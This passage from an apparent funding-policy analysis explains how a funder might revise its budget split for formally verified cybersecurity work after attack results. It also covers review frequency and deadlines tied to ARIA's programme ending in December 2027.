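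A single good result should usually change the split less than a bad one. Suppose a funder thinks a verified component is equally likely to be strong or weak, and attackers have a 5% chance per attempt of breaking a strong component and a 40% chance of breaking a weak one. After one failed attempt, the funder's confidence that the component is strong rises from 50% to 61%, and after three it reaches 80%. If the first attempt succeeds, it falls to 11%. The funder should also find out how the attackers got in, since a stolen password and a wrong specification need different repairs.

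Individual projects need frequent reviews. In each of ARIA's eight-week cycles, a team builds and verifies for six weeks, attackers spend a week trying to break the result, and the team then chooses its next target. The overall split can change more slowly, perhaps once a year, with an extra review if one of the events in the table happens. If the formal weight rises from 1 to 1.5, the best formal share goes from 25% to 33%, but keeping the old split costs less than 2% of the budget. Hiring and dismissing people could easily cost more than that. If the weight doubles to 2, the best share becomes 40% and keeping the old split costs about 5%, which is a better reason to change it. Even then, the funder can usually change the split through new grants and let existing ones finish.

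ARIA's programme ends in December 2027, and some of its teams will need new funding to stay together. ARIA allowed about six months between opening the competition for the £18 million and starting the work. A funder who needs as long should review the split and decide whether to support these teams by June 2027. By then, any cybersecurity team that started on schedule will have completed five cycles.
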